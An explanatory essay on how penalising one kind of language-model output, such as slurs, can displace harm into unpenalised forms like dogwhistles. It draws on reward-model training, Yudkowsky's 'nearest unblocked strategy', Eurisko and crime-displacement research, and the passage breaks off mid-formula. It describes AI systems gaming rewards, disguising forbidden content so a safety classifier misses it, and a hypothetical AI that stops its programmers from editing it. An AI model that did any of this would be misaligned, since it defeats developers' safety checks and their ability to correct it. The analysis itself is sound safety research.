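# Displacement into unpenalised categories when one kind of bad output is suppressed

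## What displacement is and how training penalises outputs

In language model training, displacement occurs when suppressing one kind of bad output causes another kind to become more common. A language model is a program that writes text, like the ones behind ChatGPT. Its developers use penalties to train it not to write certain things, such as slurs, sexual content and instructions for making weapons. A penalty is any training signal that makes an output less likely. Developers can only penalise what they detect, and the same harm, or a different one, may appear in forms that nobody penalises.

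A developer who wants to remove antisemitic slurs may give a low score to every output that contains one. After some training, the slurs are nearly gone. The model may now write something harmless instead, as the developer hoped. But it may also write "we need to end the cosmopolitan experiment", an example from *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues, 2023). Most readers take "cosmopolitan" to mean worldly, but a small in-group takes it to mean Jewish, which makes the word a dogwhistle. The model may also write a story that contains no insults but gives every swindler a Jewish name, or it may insult Muslims if the developer's list of slurs did not include anti-Muslim ones.

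### How a penalty reaches the model

A language model works one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. The probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities at each step. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on this kind of training, gives the general formula; for an output of three tokens, $a$, $b$ and $c$, it comes to

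$$P(abc) = P(a) \cdot P(b \mid a) \cdot P(c \mid ab),$$

where $P(b \mid a)$ is the probability that $b$ comes next after $a$. If the three steps have probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the whole output has a probability of 0.01. The model computes these probabilities from its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. At each step the probabilities of all possible tokens add up to one, so a model that becomes less likely to produce one word must become more likely to produce something else. That could be a polite word, a refusal or a dogwhistle, and the sum alone does not settle which.

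The parameters get most of their content from pretraining, in which the model practises predicting the next token of an enormous amount of text, mainly from the web. The model can therefore usually produce bad substitutes before anyone penalises its outputs. When Mendelsohn and colleagues asked GPT-3, now a very old model, for examples of dogwhistles, it produced 153 of the 340 in their glossary.

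Penalties mostly come afterwards, and they need some automatic way to recognise bad output. This can be a list of banned words or, commonly, a surface classifier, a program that scores text for harm mainly by its wording. The best known is the Perspective API, which Google's Jigsaw unit offers for moderating online comments. It estimates the probability, from 0 to 1, that a reader would find a text toxic. Mendelsohn and colleagues filled 237 hateful sentence templates with slurs, ordinary group names or dogwhistles, and ran the resulting 7,665 sentences through it. The dogwhistle versions scored lowest. Slurs scored lower on average than ordinary names such as "Jewish", perhaps because the classifier does not recognise some slurs as words for groups.

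Code words do not reliably get past such a classifier, though. *How toxic is antisemitism?* (2023) tested Perspective on German posts from Telegram and Twitter and found that replacing direct mentions of Jews with code words lowered the score in most cases, but that some codes raised it. Perspective also did not rate a plain statement of Holocaust denial as toxic, yet gave a very high score to a statement critical of the Holocaust. A penalty based on scores like these is a narrow penalty, meaning that a listed word, phrase or category triggers it whether or not the harm is present.

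Developers use reinforcement learning to train a model on a score. The model writes several outputs for the same prompt, each output gets a score called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-reward outputs more likely and low-reward outputs less likely. *Text Detoxification* (2025) applies this to rewriting toxic sentences. Part of the reward is a classifier's probability that the new sentence is non-toxic, and part is a measure of how well it keeps the original meaning. The algorithm compares each output's reward with the average for its prompt, so a below-average reward acts as a penalty even if it is positive. The training is meant to produce a politer sentence with the same content, but a sentence that kept the insult by using a code word the classifier did not flag would also earn a high reward.

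Unlike a classifier of this sort, which scores one property, a reward model scores the whole answer. People or other AI systems compare pairs of answers and mark the better one, and developers train a language model on those comparisons until it can score any text. Lambert calls the resulting signal "at best a proxy objective", meaning that it stands in for what people want and can differ from it.

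OpenAI's GPT-5 gives an idea of what a penalty looks like at a large laboratory. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe a reward that multiplies two scores, each between 0 and 1:

$$r = h \cdot s,$$

where $h$ is helpfulness and $s$ is safety. A severe violation of policy gets $s = 0$ and so earns nothing, however useful it is. Suppose a user asks how to ignite a firework charge from a distance. Exact currents and resistances might score $h = 0.9$ and $s = 0$; a general answer that points to the safety standards might score $h = 0.5$ and $s = 1$. The rewards are 0 and 0.5, and training moves the model towards the general answer. Here the developers planned the substitute, and it is a benign one. Nor is the penalty especially narrow, since OpenAI rewrote its policy on wrongdoing to turn on whether an answer would materially lower the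 barrier to harmful action. Still, the safety score follows a written policy for the category of the prompt (erotic content, privacy and so on), and a harm that the policy leaves out would presumably cost the model nothing.

Developers can also train without a reward model by using direct preference optimization (DPO). They train on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one labelled chosen and the other rejected, and each update raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. If all the rejected answers contain slurs, the pairs carry no direct information about a dogwhistle that appears in none of them. *IF-GUIDE* (Coalson, Bae and colleagues, 2025) penalises individual tokens instead. It estimates which tokens in the training data contribute most to toxic output, selects up to 2% of the total, and adds a term to the training objective that lowers their probability.

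It is hard to predict how far the effects of any such signal will spread. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case that involved a reward rather than a penalty. A reward signal meant to encourage a playful "Nerdy" personality in ChatGPT scored answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers without them in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited. Mentions of goblins increased, and they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers written without the Nerdy instruction, where the reward had never applied. OpenAI adds that developers may reuse a model's outputs as training data, which can spread a habit further. If the effects of rewards spread like this, the effects of penalties may too, and a penalty on slurs could also reduce dogwhistles.

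### Three kinds of substitute

A substitute is the output that replaces the suppressed one. Bad substitutes differ in how much of the original harm they keep.

Some displaced outputs keep the same meaning and change only the words, such as "cosmopolitan" for "Jewish" or a misspelled slur. Social media users do the same with algospeak, altering or replacing words they expect a platform's algorithm to penalise. A better detector can in principle catch these rewordings, because the meaning has not changed.

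Other substitutes carry the same harm indirectly. The story about swindlers contains no explicit insult and no phrase that could be translated back into a slur. Research on prejudice in models separates overt bias, which is openly stated prejudice about a named group, from covert bias, which appears only in indirect tasks or cues. For example, a model shows covert bias when it recommends worse jobs to people whose names are the only clue to their background.

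The boundary between rewording and indirect harm is blurry because coded terms range gradually from synonyms to insinuations. Mendelsohn and colleagues distinguish dogwhistles that directly name a group, such as "cosmopolitan", from descriptors that only evoke one, such as "inner city", and from slogans that also have an ordinary use, such as "law and order".

Finally, the substitute may be a different kind of harm. For example, slurs may become less common while insults against another group, or bad medical advice, become more common. Coincidence is hardest to rule out in these cases. A model that can no longer use a slur might plausibly use a synonym, but it is harder to explain why it would start recommending the wrong dose of a drug. A new round of training also changes many things besides the use of slurs, and any of them could have caused the increase.

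### Harm in one output and harm across many

*Characteristics of Harmful Text* (Rauh, Mellor et al., 2022) distinguishes instance harm, which a single output does by itself, from distributional harm, which appears only in the aggregate. A slur is an instance harm. The sentence "He was a doctor" is harmless, but a model may do distributional harm if it makes doctors male far more often than any other gender when nothing in the prompt calls for it. Researchers can measure instance harm by counting bad outputs, but for distributional harm they have to compare groups, for instance by the average sentiment of what the model writes about each.

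This matters for penalties because the training methods above score one output, or one pair of outputs, at a time. The reward that Yuan and colleagues describe depends only on the prompt and the final answer. "He was a doctor" would pass every time, and no individual score would reflect the pattern.

Wyer, Black and Al Moubayed (2026), in *Harm Laundering in GPT Models*, offer a case from real models. They collected 450,000 completions of openings such as "Women can" and "Men can" from 15 OpenAI models, ranging from GPT-2 to GPT-5. Clusters of text about sexual violence, common in the early models' output about women, had vanished by GPT-4, but differences between the groups remained. With no further instructions, GPT-5 named breast cancer in 701 of 10,000 completions about men and in none of 10,000 about women. Three classifiers scored the cluster of breast-cancer texts as non-toxic, and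 human annotators flagged none of the 23 they checked.

It is unclear whether this gap is a harm. "Men can get breast cancer" is worth writing because it surprises people, and the same sentence about women would not. Rauh and colleagues warn about a closely related effect that linguists call marking, in which text tends to state the unusual case and leave the usual one unsaid. Wyer and colleagues report a pattern across generations of models and do not attribute it to any one training step. But the example shows how there can be a large difference between groups even when every text gets a clean score.

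### Measuring displacement

Suppose a model writes 1,000 outputs, of which 100 contain slurs, 50 contain coded insults, and none contain both. After the developer penalises slurs, only 5 of the next 1,000 outputs contain one. We can't tell from that drop whether coded insults became more or less common.

If they stayed at 50, that is persistence: the unpenalised bad output remains at the level it had before the penalty. If they rose because of the penalty, that is displacement. If they fell along with the slurs, that is spread of suppression. The diversion share puts a number on it, by dividing the rise in the substitute by the fall in the penalised output:

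$$\text{diversion share} = \frac{\text{coded insults after} - 50}{100 - 5}.$$

| Coded insults after | Diversion share | Slurs plus coded insults (150 before) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 55 | Persistence |
| 60 | about 11% | 65 | Slight displacement |
| 120 | about 74% | 125 | Heavy displacement |
| 20 | about −32% | 25 | Spread of suppression |

The total falls in all four cases, even where coded insults more than double, so displacement does not by itself mean that a penalty has backfired. The total would rise only if the diversion share exceeded 100%, which here means more than 145 coded insults. Comparing totals in this way assumes that a coded insult is exactly as bad as a slur. If it were one and a half times as bad, say because readers are slower to recognise and reject it, the harm would be 175 before the penalty and 185 in the heavy case, and the penalty would have made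 things worse.

A test that counts only slurs shows the same 95% fall in every row, so it does not distinguish the best outcome from the worst. A surface classifier that misses most coded insults is not much better.

Counting both kinds of output is necessary, but it can't by itself show that the penalty caused displacement. Coded insults might have risen from 50 to 60 for an unrelated reason, such as new training data. Isolating the penalty's effect requires comparing two copies of a model that differ only in the penalty. Yuan and colleagues built a pair close to this, with the same architecture and the same remaining training data, to compare two styles of safety training. Wyer and colleagues compared successive generations of models, which differ in almost every way.

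The two categories also have to be separate. Coalson and colleagues measured explicit and implicit toxicity in Pythia-1B, a small open model, with and without their token penalty, drawing 25 completions for each prompt. With the penalty, the share of prompts with at least one explicitly toxic completion fell from 59% to 6.5%, and the share with at least one implicitly toxic completion fell from 56% to 23%. The suppression may have spread to implicit toxicity, but some of the second fall may be the first measured again, because both classifiers ran on the same completions and a text full of expletives and stereotypes could count as both. Categories of harm may also overlap inside a model. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) found, in three models, that the weights (parameters) behind different kinds of harmful output overlap substantially with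 one another and very little with those behind answers to trivia questions.

Researchers and commentators disagree about which row of the table is typical. Some think a narrow penalty normally causes displacement, because training moves a model to the nearest unpenalised alternative. Others think displacement is partial at most, so suppression usually lowers the total and often spreads to similar outputs. A third group thinks the other harm was already present at about the same level and became noticeable only once the slurs had gone.

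## The view that behaviour moves to the nearest unpenalised alternative

People who expect a narrow penalty to cause displacement usually start from the idea that if a system searches for the highest-scoring option and a developer lowers that option's score, the system picks the runner-up. The runner-up may well have the same fault, since it probably scored highly for the same reason.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of advanced AI, named this problem in 2015. His article *Nearest unblocked strategy*, written for Arbital, a website that explained ideas in AI safety, illustrates it with a story about an AI built to make people happy.

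### The happiness example

The AI in the story has the goal of maximising a score that rises with the happiness of human brains. At first it organises files, tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. The programmers are encouraged and give it more computing power. It can now consider more actions, including giving people heroin, which scores higher than telling jokes. The programmers notice the plan before the AI carries it out and subtract 100 points from any event that counts as the AI administering heroin, after which the AI finds one new plan after another.

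| The AI's plan | The programmers' patch |
|---|---|
| Give people heroin | A penalty for administering heroin |
| Give people cocaine | Penalties for the other prohibited drugs |
| Research a new drug that is on no list | A penalty for forcibly administering any psychoactive drug |
| Build a separate machine to administer heroin | The same penalty for machines in general |
| Pay humans to administer heroin | A penalty for drugging people against their will, whoever does it |
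| Run advertisements so that people take heroin voluntarily | A penalty for AIs that persuade people to use drugs |
| Alter people's brains to produce opiates of their own | None, because the AI can now prevent further edits |

After the sixth patch the AI goes back to the garbage, and all seems well until it becomes too capable for anyone to edit.

In symbols, let $U_i$ be the AI's scoring rule in round $i$ and $P_i$ the penalty that the programmers introduce. The next rule is

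$$U_{i+1} = U_i - P_i.$$

Each penalty makes the AI drop the plan it targets, but the AI still gets points for happy brain states. Suppose heroin scores 100, cocaine 98 and jokes 20. A penalty of 100 takes heroin down to 0 and leaves cocaine on top. If the AI did not yet know about cocaine, jokes would win, and the penalty would look like a success until the AI learned about cocaine.

Yudkowsky expects this to keep happening when the AI is searching for anything that meets its criterion, there are too many options for the programmers to check, and the programmers can't define exactly what they value. Banning the centre square in tic-tac-toe leaves no loophole, because there are only nine squares and nobody could overlook one that works like the centre. Chess has far too many positions to check, but programmers can define a win exactly, so they don't have to keep forbidding bad moves. They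 can't define human happiness exactly or check every way an AI might pursue it. Yudkowsky adds that people often behave like the AI in the story. When a government outlaws a profitable practice, businesses tend to switch to something very similar that is just within the law.

Yudkowsky argues that telling an AI to avoid all the bad ways of making people happy would not be enough, because a word like "bad" hides a great deal of detail. The word "poisonous", for example, covers a set of molecules whose boundary is too complicated to define with a few labelled examples.

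Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, illustrates the same problem with a cleaning robot that knocks over a white vase. The programmers forbid it to break white vases, and it breaks a blue one. They forbid that too, and it breaks a red one. Armstrong asks whether the robot could treat the growing list of patches as examples of what the programmers mean, and infer that it should leave all vases alone. Even the first patch requires some such inference, since the robot has to recognise white vases in every room and in all lighting.

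This is much closer to how language models learn, since penalising particular texts also affects texts the model has not yet written. If the effect extends only to other slurs, coded insults survive. Yudkowsky's argument gives a reason to worry about that gap, but only experiments can determine how wide it is for a given model.

Paul Christiano, who helped to develop training from human feedback, raised a different objection in the comments on Arbital. He accepted the reasoning but doubted that sensible people would build such a system. He thought that maximising a simple goal with an improvised penalty attached looked "totally doomed", and he expected developers to look for designs that did not maximise an explicitly defined goal. Yudkowsky replied that advanced systems would probably end up maximising something over a rich set of options whatever their designers intended. The disagreement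 is relevant to language models because developers now train them on rewards that include penalties, but the resulting model does not list every possible answer and pick the highest-scoring one.

### Eurisko and the fleets

The best-known real case of a program finding new loopholes after a game's organisers changed the rules is Eurisko, which Douglas Lenat describes in *EURISKO* (1983). The program was built to discover rules of thumb, and Lenat used it to design fleets for a war game called Traveller TCS. A fleet could have up to 100 ships, each with about 50 adjustable features, so Eurisko could not try every design. It started with a fleet of 20 large ships, much like those most human players brought, then altered them, simulated battles between the variants, and drew new design rules from the winners.

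The fleet for the 1981 tournament had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. It also had one tiny ship so agile that almost nothing could hit it. In the final, Lenat pointed out to his opponent that if Eurisko's side began to lose, it could leave this ship at the front, withdraw and repair the others, and in effect restart the battle. The opponent gave up without fighting.

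The organisers then prohibited the repair of damaged ships, which made the tiny ship nearly useless. Eurisko designed a different fleet for 1982, and again its opponent in the final resigned before a shot was fired. The organisers planned further changes for 1983. Many of Eurisko's discoveries were loopholes. For example, one rule cut a damaged ship's crew to the next lower power of ten, so that 370 people became 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit on the crew still left enough people to run the ship.

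The case fits two of Yudkowsky's conditions very well, since the rule changes never altered the goal of winning and the space of designs was enormous. It fits the word "nearest" badly, since the typical ship was slow and armoured in 1981 but very fast and unarmoured in 1982. Blocking the best option leads to the next-best one, which will resemble the blocked option only if similar options have similar scores. A developer who penalised slurs and then checked only for synonyms of slurs could miss a substitute that was very different from a slur.

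It's also unclear how much of this the program did. According to *Eurisko, the computer with a mind of its own*, by the journalist George Johnson for the Alicia Patterson Foundation, the first winning fleet took about 10,000 simulated battles to develop. Lenat reviewed the results after about every 12 hours of computing, deleted rules he thought were wrong and rewarded ones he liked, and he gave himself 60% of the credit. *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win*, a sceptical online post, concludes that Lenat probably won the tournament himself, using Eurisko as a tool. What a person does when deliberately looking for loopholes is weak evidence about what a language model will do after a round of training.

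Many newer cases involve no such person. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) collects anecdotes from several branches of AI, including simulated agents that used a bug in a physics engine to "surf" on boxes. It also includes cases in which language models did this sort of thing, although they learned from human writing and might be expected to have the common sense to avoid it. Anecdotes like these establish that trained systems exploit loopholes, but not how often a penalty leads them to do so, because people don't collect stories about penalties that worked.

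### Objectives that leave something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a proof rather than anecdotes. In its model, a person cares about $L$ attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but gives a robot an objective that includes only $J < L$ of them. A state of the world $s$ is possible only if $C(s) \le 0$, and $C$ rises with every attribute, so once $C(s) = 0$ the robot can increase one attribute only by decreasing another. Each attribute $k$ also has a minimum value, $b_k$.

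Their example is a site that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the squares of these four values can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard, and the designers set the system to maximise only revenue and engagement. Suppose the minimum for each value is zero, and the site starts with 2 each for revenue and engagement and 6 each for diversity and well-being, a total of 16. At first the system can raise revenue and engagement with little loss to the others, and the total may rise as high as 20, with 5 for each value. But the system continues until revenue and engagement are about 7.1 each and diversity and well-being are zero, which brings the total down to 14.1.

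The first theorem generalises this outcome: if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute that the objective omits is at its minimum. Otherwise, the robot could lower an omitted attribute slightly, use the freed room to raise one that the objective includes, and get a higher score, so the state would not be final.

The floor might be tolerable, so the second theorem gives conditions under which the outcome is bad. The main one is that, for any level of utility, the states that are both possible and at least that good form a compact set. Roughly, this means that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. When this holds, fully optimising an incomplete objective can bring the person's utility down to any given level or lower, provided the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse, that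 the guarantee fails without compactness.

For a language model, one attribute could be freedom from slurs and another freedom from coded insults, with only slurs penalised. The proof applies if the model can reduce slurs by writing more coded insults, and cannot reduce them without making some other attribute worse. This may be true when a user insists on an insult. But if the model can write a polite sentence instead, both attributes improve together and the proof does not apply. The theorem also concerns optimisation that runs to its limit. In the example above, the site was better off after two incomplete steps than at the start.

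The same paper also shows that repeated patching can work. It assumes that the person can replace the objective at regular intervals, always including the $J$ attributes that matter most at that moment, and that the robot gives up an omitted attribute only when it gains by doing so. Under these assumptions, each small enough step makes the person better off. Yudkowsky's programmers also patch repeatedly, but they fail because their AI takes big leaps as it becomes more capable and eventually resists editing. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's person sees the whole state of the world and can always change the objective. A developer who cannot detect coded insults does not see the whole state.

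Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, concede that a designer can usually patch any single failure after finding it. Their worry is that there are too many possible failures to list. They prove that an objective is safe for a highly capable agent only if it contains at least this many bits of information about what the designer wants:

$$\frac{1}{p} \; d_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(V) \,\|\, \mathrm{Bern}(v)\big).$$

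Here $p$ is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a chosen outcome, taking whichever outcome is easiest. $V$ is the lowest acceptable value, and $v$ is slightly above the average value the agent would achieve by pursuing an arbitrary goal. The function $d_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart two probabilities are. With $V = 0.5$, $v = 0.01$ and $p$ at one in a million, the bound is about 2.3 million bits, or 290 kilobytes, which any developer could supply. The bound becomes prohibitive only when $p$ or $v$ is much smaller. Marklund and colleagues think this is realistic. For an agent that maintains software, they suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that there are perhaps millions or billions of outcomes to specify.

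The theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning about heroin teaches the agent nothing about cocaine. Marklund and colleagues call this a limitation and prove a second version in which outcomes form clusters and the agent generalises perfectly within a cluster but not at all between clusters. The three camps' disagreement is roughly about whether slurs and coded insults would belong to the same cluster, so the theorem cannot settle it.

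### Effort moves to what someone measures

Economists had studied a similar problem in employment long before. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters thought the teachers would work harder, while opponents thought they would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing to drill the basic skills on the test.

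In the model, a teacher chooses an amount of effort $t_1$ for basic skills, which the test measures, and $t_2$ for higher-order thinking, which it does not. Effort has a personal cost $C(t_1, t_2)$. Teachers do some of both even without a bonus, because a certain amount of work is pleasant. If a bonus induces one more unit of $t_1$, then $t_2$ changes by

$$-\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}},$$

where $C_{12}$ is how much extra work on basic skills raises the marginal cost of teaching higher-order thinking, and $C_{22}$ is how quickly that marginal cost rises by itself. If the ratio $C_{12}/C_{22}$ is 0.5, each unit gained on the test costs half a unit elsewhere, rather like a diversion share of 50%. But $C_{12}$ can also be negative. Perhaps pupils who know their grammar are easier to teach to write essays. Then the bonus increases both kinds of effort, which would be the equivalent of suppression that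 spreads.

In this theory, whether measured tasks crowd out unmeasured ones depends on the sign of $C_{12}$. The best bonus also depends on $C_{12}$. If the school values both skills equally, at 1 per unit of effort, and risk plays no part, the best bonus is $1 - C_{12}/C_{22}$, which is 0.5 when the ratio is 0.5 and 1.5 when the ratio is −0.5.

Holmstrom and Milgrom then focus on the case where the burden on the worker depends only on total effort, so the tasks always compete. If the unmeasured task is also essential, meaning the work is worthless without it, the best contract is a fixed wage with no bonus. The equivalent advice for a developer who can detect slurs but not coded insults would be to leave slurs unpenalised. That would make sense only if avoiding slurs used up something the model needs for avoiding coded insults.

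Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, carry the model over to AI systems. An answer has $N$ dimensions of quality, and the evaluation covers only the first $K$. The AI has a fixed budget of effort to divide among them, and effort $e_i$ on dimension $i$ produces quality $g_i(e_i)$, with diminishing returns. The developer values dimension $i$ at $w_i$, and the evaluation rewards it at $r_i$. The AI behaves as if it were maximising the sum of $\tilde{w}_i \, g_i(e_i)$. For a dimension that the evaluation covers, the effective weight $\tilde{w}_i$ mixes the developer's value with the reward:

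$$\tilde{w}_i = (1-\lambda)\, w_i + \lambda\, r_i.$$

For a dimension that nobody measures, the reward term drops out and only $(1-\lambda)\, w_i$ is left.

The alignment gap $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, represents how far the evaluation drives the AI's behaviour, rather than values the AI shares with the developer. The distortion index is the effective weight divided by the true weight, $D_i = \tilde{w}_i / w_i$. It equals $1-\lambda$ for every unmeasured dimension and is higher for every measured one.

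Wang and Huang's Proposition 1 compares this AI with an ideal one that divides the same budget as the developer would want. The real AI puts no more effort than the ideal one into any unmeasured dimension, and normally less. It divides its effort differently, and the total value of its work is lower. The proof is that if the real AI put more effort than the ideal one into the dimensions with the lowest distortion index, it would also have to put more into all the others, which would exceed the budget.

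Take an example with three equally valued dimensions: helpfulness, avoiding slurs and avoiding coded insults. Each $w_i$ is 1, quality is the square root of effort, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. The developer measures only helpfulness, with a reward weight of 2. The effective weights are then

$$0.5 \times 2 + 0.5 \times 1 = 1.5 \quad \text{for helpfulness, and} \quad 0.5 \times 1 = 0.5 \quad \text{for the others.}$$

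The AI does best when a little more effort would bring the same weighted gain in every dimension. Because gains grow with the square root of effort, the best effort for each dimension is proportional to the square of its effective weight. The squared weights are 2.25 for helpfulness and 0.25 for each of the two unmeasured dimensions. Each unmeasured dimension therefore gets $0.25/2.75$, or about 9% of the effort, compared with 33% in the ideal case.

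The 33% figure describes an ideal AI that never existed, so the difference between 33% and 9% does not show a fall after the developer began measuring. Finding out what a penalty does requires comparing the same AI before and after it. The table shows the result of adding a penalty on slurs, also with weight 2, calculated in two ways.

| | Helpfulness | Avoiding slurs | Avoiding coded insults | Total quality |
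|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal AI | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.73 |
| Before the penalty ($\lambda = 0.5$) | 82% | 9% | 9% | 1.51 |
| After it, $\lambda$ still 0.5 | 47% | 47% | 5% | 1.61 |
| After it, $\lambda$ down to 0.2 | 41% | 41% | 18% | 1.71 |

If the alignment gap stays the same, the AI puts less effort into avoiding coded insults than before, although total quality improves. If the training also brings the AI's values closer to the developer's, so that $\lambda$ falls to 0.2, that effort doubles. Proposition 1 is true in both cases, since 5% and 18% are both less than 33%, so it can't be used to distinguish displacement from its opposite. Wang and Huang write in their introduction that fixes tend to lead to new forms of gaming in places nobody was monitoring, but this is an observation about the field, and the proposition does not prove it.

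They also discuss qualities that improve together. Careful reasoning may make an answer both more accurate and more coherent, in which case measuring accuracy also improves coherence. They point out that this weakens the distortion but doesn't remove it, as long as some unmeasured dimension is imperfectly tied to the measured ones. This is true relative to the ideal, but it leaves open whether the unmeasured dimension gets better or worse than it was before.

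Wang and Huang are less convincing in their reply to the objection that a reward model judging a whole answer could cover every dimension at once. They argue that a single score is only one dimension of feedback, but the AI in their own model maximises a single weighted sum. If one score weighted every quality properly, the AI would divide its effort just as the developer wanted. In practice, someone would still have to find out what the qualities are. Wang and Huang expect this to get harder as AI systems gain tools, because pairs of tools can interact in ways that need checking, and 10 tools make 45 pairs while 20 make 190.

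### When the assumptions hold for a language model

All the effort models depend on a budget that the AI actually uses up. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) defines effort as the number of tokens that an AI agent uses on a task, at a fixed cost per token. By that definition, checking the facts in a long answer takes a lot of effort, and a model under pressure to be brief might well check less if the reward covered only politeness. But a polite word takes about as many tokens as a slur, so avoiding slurs should leave almost the whole budget for everything else. There is therefore little reason to expect the model to put less effort into avoiding coded insults.

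Model capacity and training time can also be scarce. Competition is most likely when the developer trains a small model to produce a lot of new behaviour in a few steps, and least likely when a large model that can already write politely is trained to drop a handful of words.

Even where the budget binds, neglect differs from substitution. A model that puts no effort into avoiding coded insults will write them at its default rate, but no more often. In the earlier example, 50 of 1,000 outputs contained coded insults before the penalty on slurs. If the model was already making no effort to avoid them, neglect would leave the figure at 50, which is persistence. Neglect could raise it to 120 only if the model had previously been suppressing coded insults. Harm laundering, Wyer and colleagues' term for cases where differences between groups remain after the openly offensive text has gone, could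 be neglect of this sort.

Yudkowsky's argument predicts active substitution only if something still rewards whatever the ban removed. Marklund and colleagues distinguish objectives that evaluate outcomes from objectives that evaluate the actions themselves, as when an AI learns to imitate people, which is what pretraining does. If a model writes slurs because similar web pages contained them, the slurs serve no further goal, so penalising them leaves no goal for the model to pursue by other means. The penalty still shifts probability to other text, which can be bad by accident. In likelihood displacement, for example, training on pairs of answers moves probability to outputs that nobody preferred.

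Reinforcement learning is different because the reward may favour the same content that the penalty is meant to stop. In the earlier firework example, the general answer earned 0.5 and the exact figures earned nothing. If the model gives the same figures in a form that the safety scorer misses, the reward is $0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$, so training favours the disguised answer over the general one. The training for rewriting toxic sentences has the same weakness. In these cases the unblocked strategy really is near the blocked one, because the reward favours the same content in both.

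A model might also acquire goals that conflict with a restriction. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes a hypothetical model that has learned to be honest and to make as much money as possible. If its concept of honesty differs even slightly from ours, and it can find a great many ways to make money, some of them will probably be honest by its standards but not by ours. This case would be the closest to Yudkowsky's AI, but it requires a model with fairly stable goals and an ability to plan, and the use of slurs in ordinary text is not evidence of either.

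Finally, the model has to produce the substitute during training, because reinforcement learning can only reward answers that the model writes. If a disguised answer appears once in 1,000 attempts and the developer samples eight answers per prompt, it will turn up about once in 125 prompts. That is enough for a long training run to make it more common, but a short run might never do so. Developers also commonly limit how far training can move a model from its pretrained state. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with the right limit, optimising even an objective that contains very little information can do better than not optimising at all, while optimising the same objective without a limit may be disastrous. Displacement of Yudkowsky's kind should therefore be most common after long training against a detector with known gaps, on prompts where users ask for the forbidden content.

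## The view that displacement is partial and suppression can spread

People who expect displacement to be partial argue that only some people will switch when they lose the easiest way of doing something, because the alternatives may take more effort, carry more risk or bring less reward. Criminologists have long counted how often offenders switch, because critics of focused policing have always objected that it just moves crime nearby.

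### Crime that moves and crime that stops

In criminology, displacement means offenders respond to a crackdown or a new lock by committing crimes elsewhere, at other times or in other ways. The opposite result is a diffusion of benefits, in which crime also falls in places or against targets the measure never covered. The equivalent here would be a penalty on slurs that also reduces coded insults.

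A police guide from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing gives two reasons why the benefits of a crime-prevention measure might spread beyond its target. Offenders don't know exactly where the measure stops, so they may overestimate its reach. They may also decide that the crime is no longer worth the trouble. If a local supermarket improves its security, a casual shoplifter is unlikely to travel to a distant one. According to the guide, people who are paying for an addiction or who make a career of crime are more likely to switch, and they are likely to choose something close to what they already know.

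Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed evaluations of measures that make crime harder in a particular setting, such as better locks or lighting. Of these evaluations, 102 included examinations for displacement or diffusion, often in several forms, for a total of 572 examinations.

| What might change | Example | Examinations | Found displacement | Found diffusion |
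|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Burglars move to the next street | 272 | 62 (23%) | 100 (37%) |
| Offence | Burglars turn to shoplifting | 140 | 36 (26%) | 22 (16%) |
| Target | Thieves choose cars without alarms | 80 | 26 (33%) | 19 (24%) |
| Tactics | Burglars break windows instead of forcing locks | 49 | 11 (22%) | 6 (12%) |
| Time | Burglars work by day instead of by night | 31 | 11 (36%) | 5 (16%) |
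| All | | 572 | 146 (26%) | 152 (27%) |

Overall, displacement and diffusion are about equally common, and close to half of the examinations found neither. People usually quote these figures against the idea that displacement is inevitable. But diffusion is as common as displacement only because of the first row. Without it, 300 examinations remain, of which 84 (28%) found displacement and 52 (17%) found diffusion. This makes the overall result hard to apply to language models. Replacing a slur with a code word is a change of tactics, and replacing slurs with dangerous medical advice is a change of offence. The closest equivalent of the next street is probably a neighbouring topic or task.

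These percentages also measure how often displacement occurred, not how much crime moved. The reviewers recorded anything consistent with displacement or diffusion, and the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing recommends using the percentages only as a general guide. Guerette and Bowers could compare the amounts of crime in 13 of the evaluations. Where crime moved to nearby places, the amount that moved was, on average, smaller than the amount the measure had prevented.

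### Measuring how much crime moves

The usual measure of size is the weighted displacement quotient (WDQ). It needs crime counts from three areas: $R$, where the measure operates; $D$, a buffer zone around it where displaced crime might go; and $C$, a comparison area that the measure should not affect. With $b$ for before and $a$ for after, the formula in the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Formulas for the WDQ and TNE to Measure Displacement and Diffusion* is

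$$\text{WDQ} = \frac{D_a/C_a - D_b/C_b}{R_a/C_a - R_b/C_b}.$$

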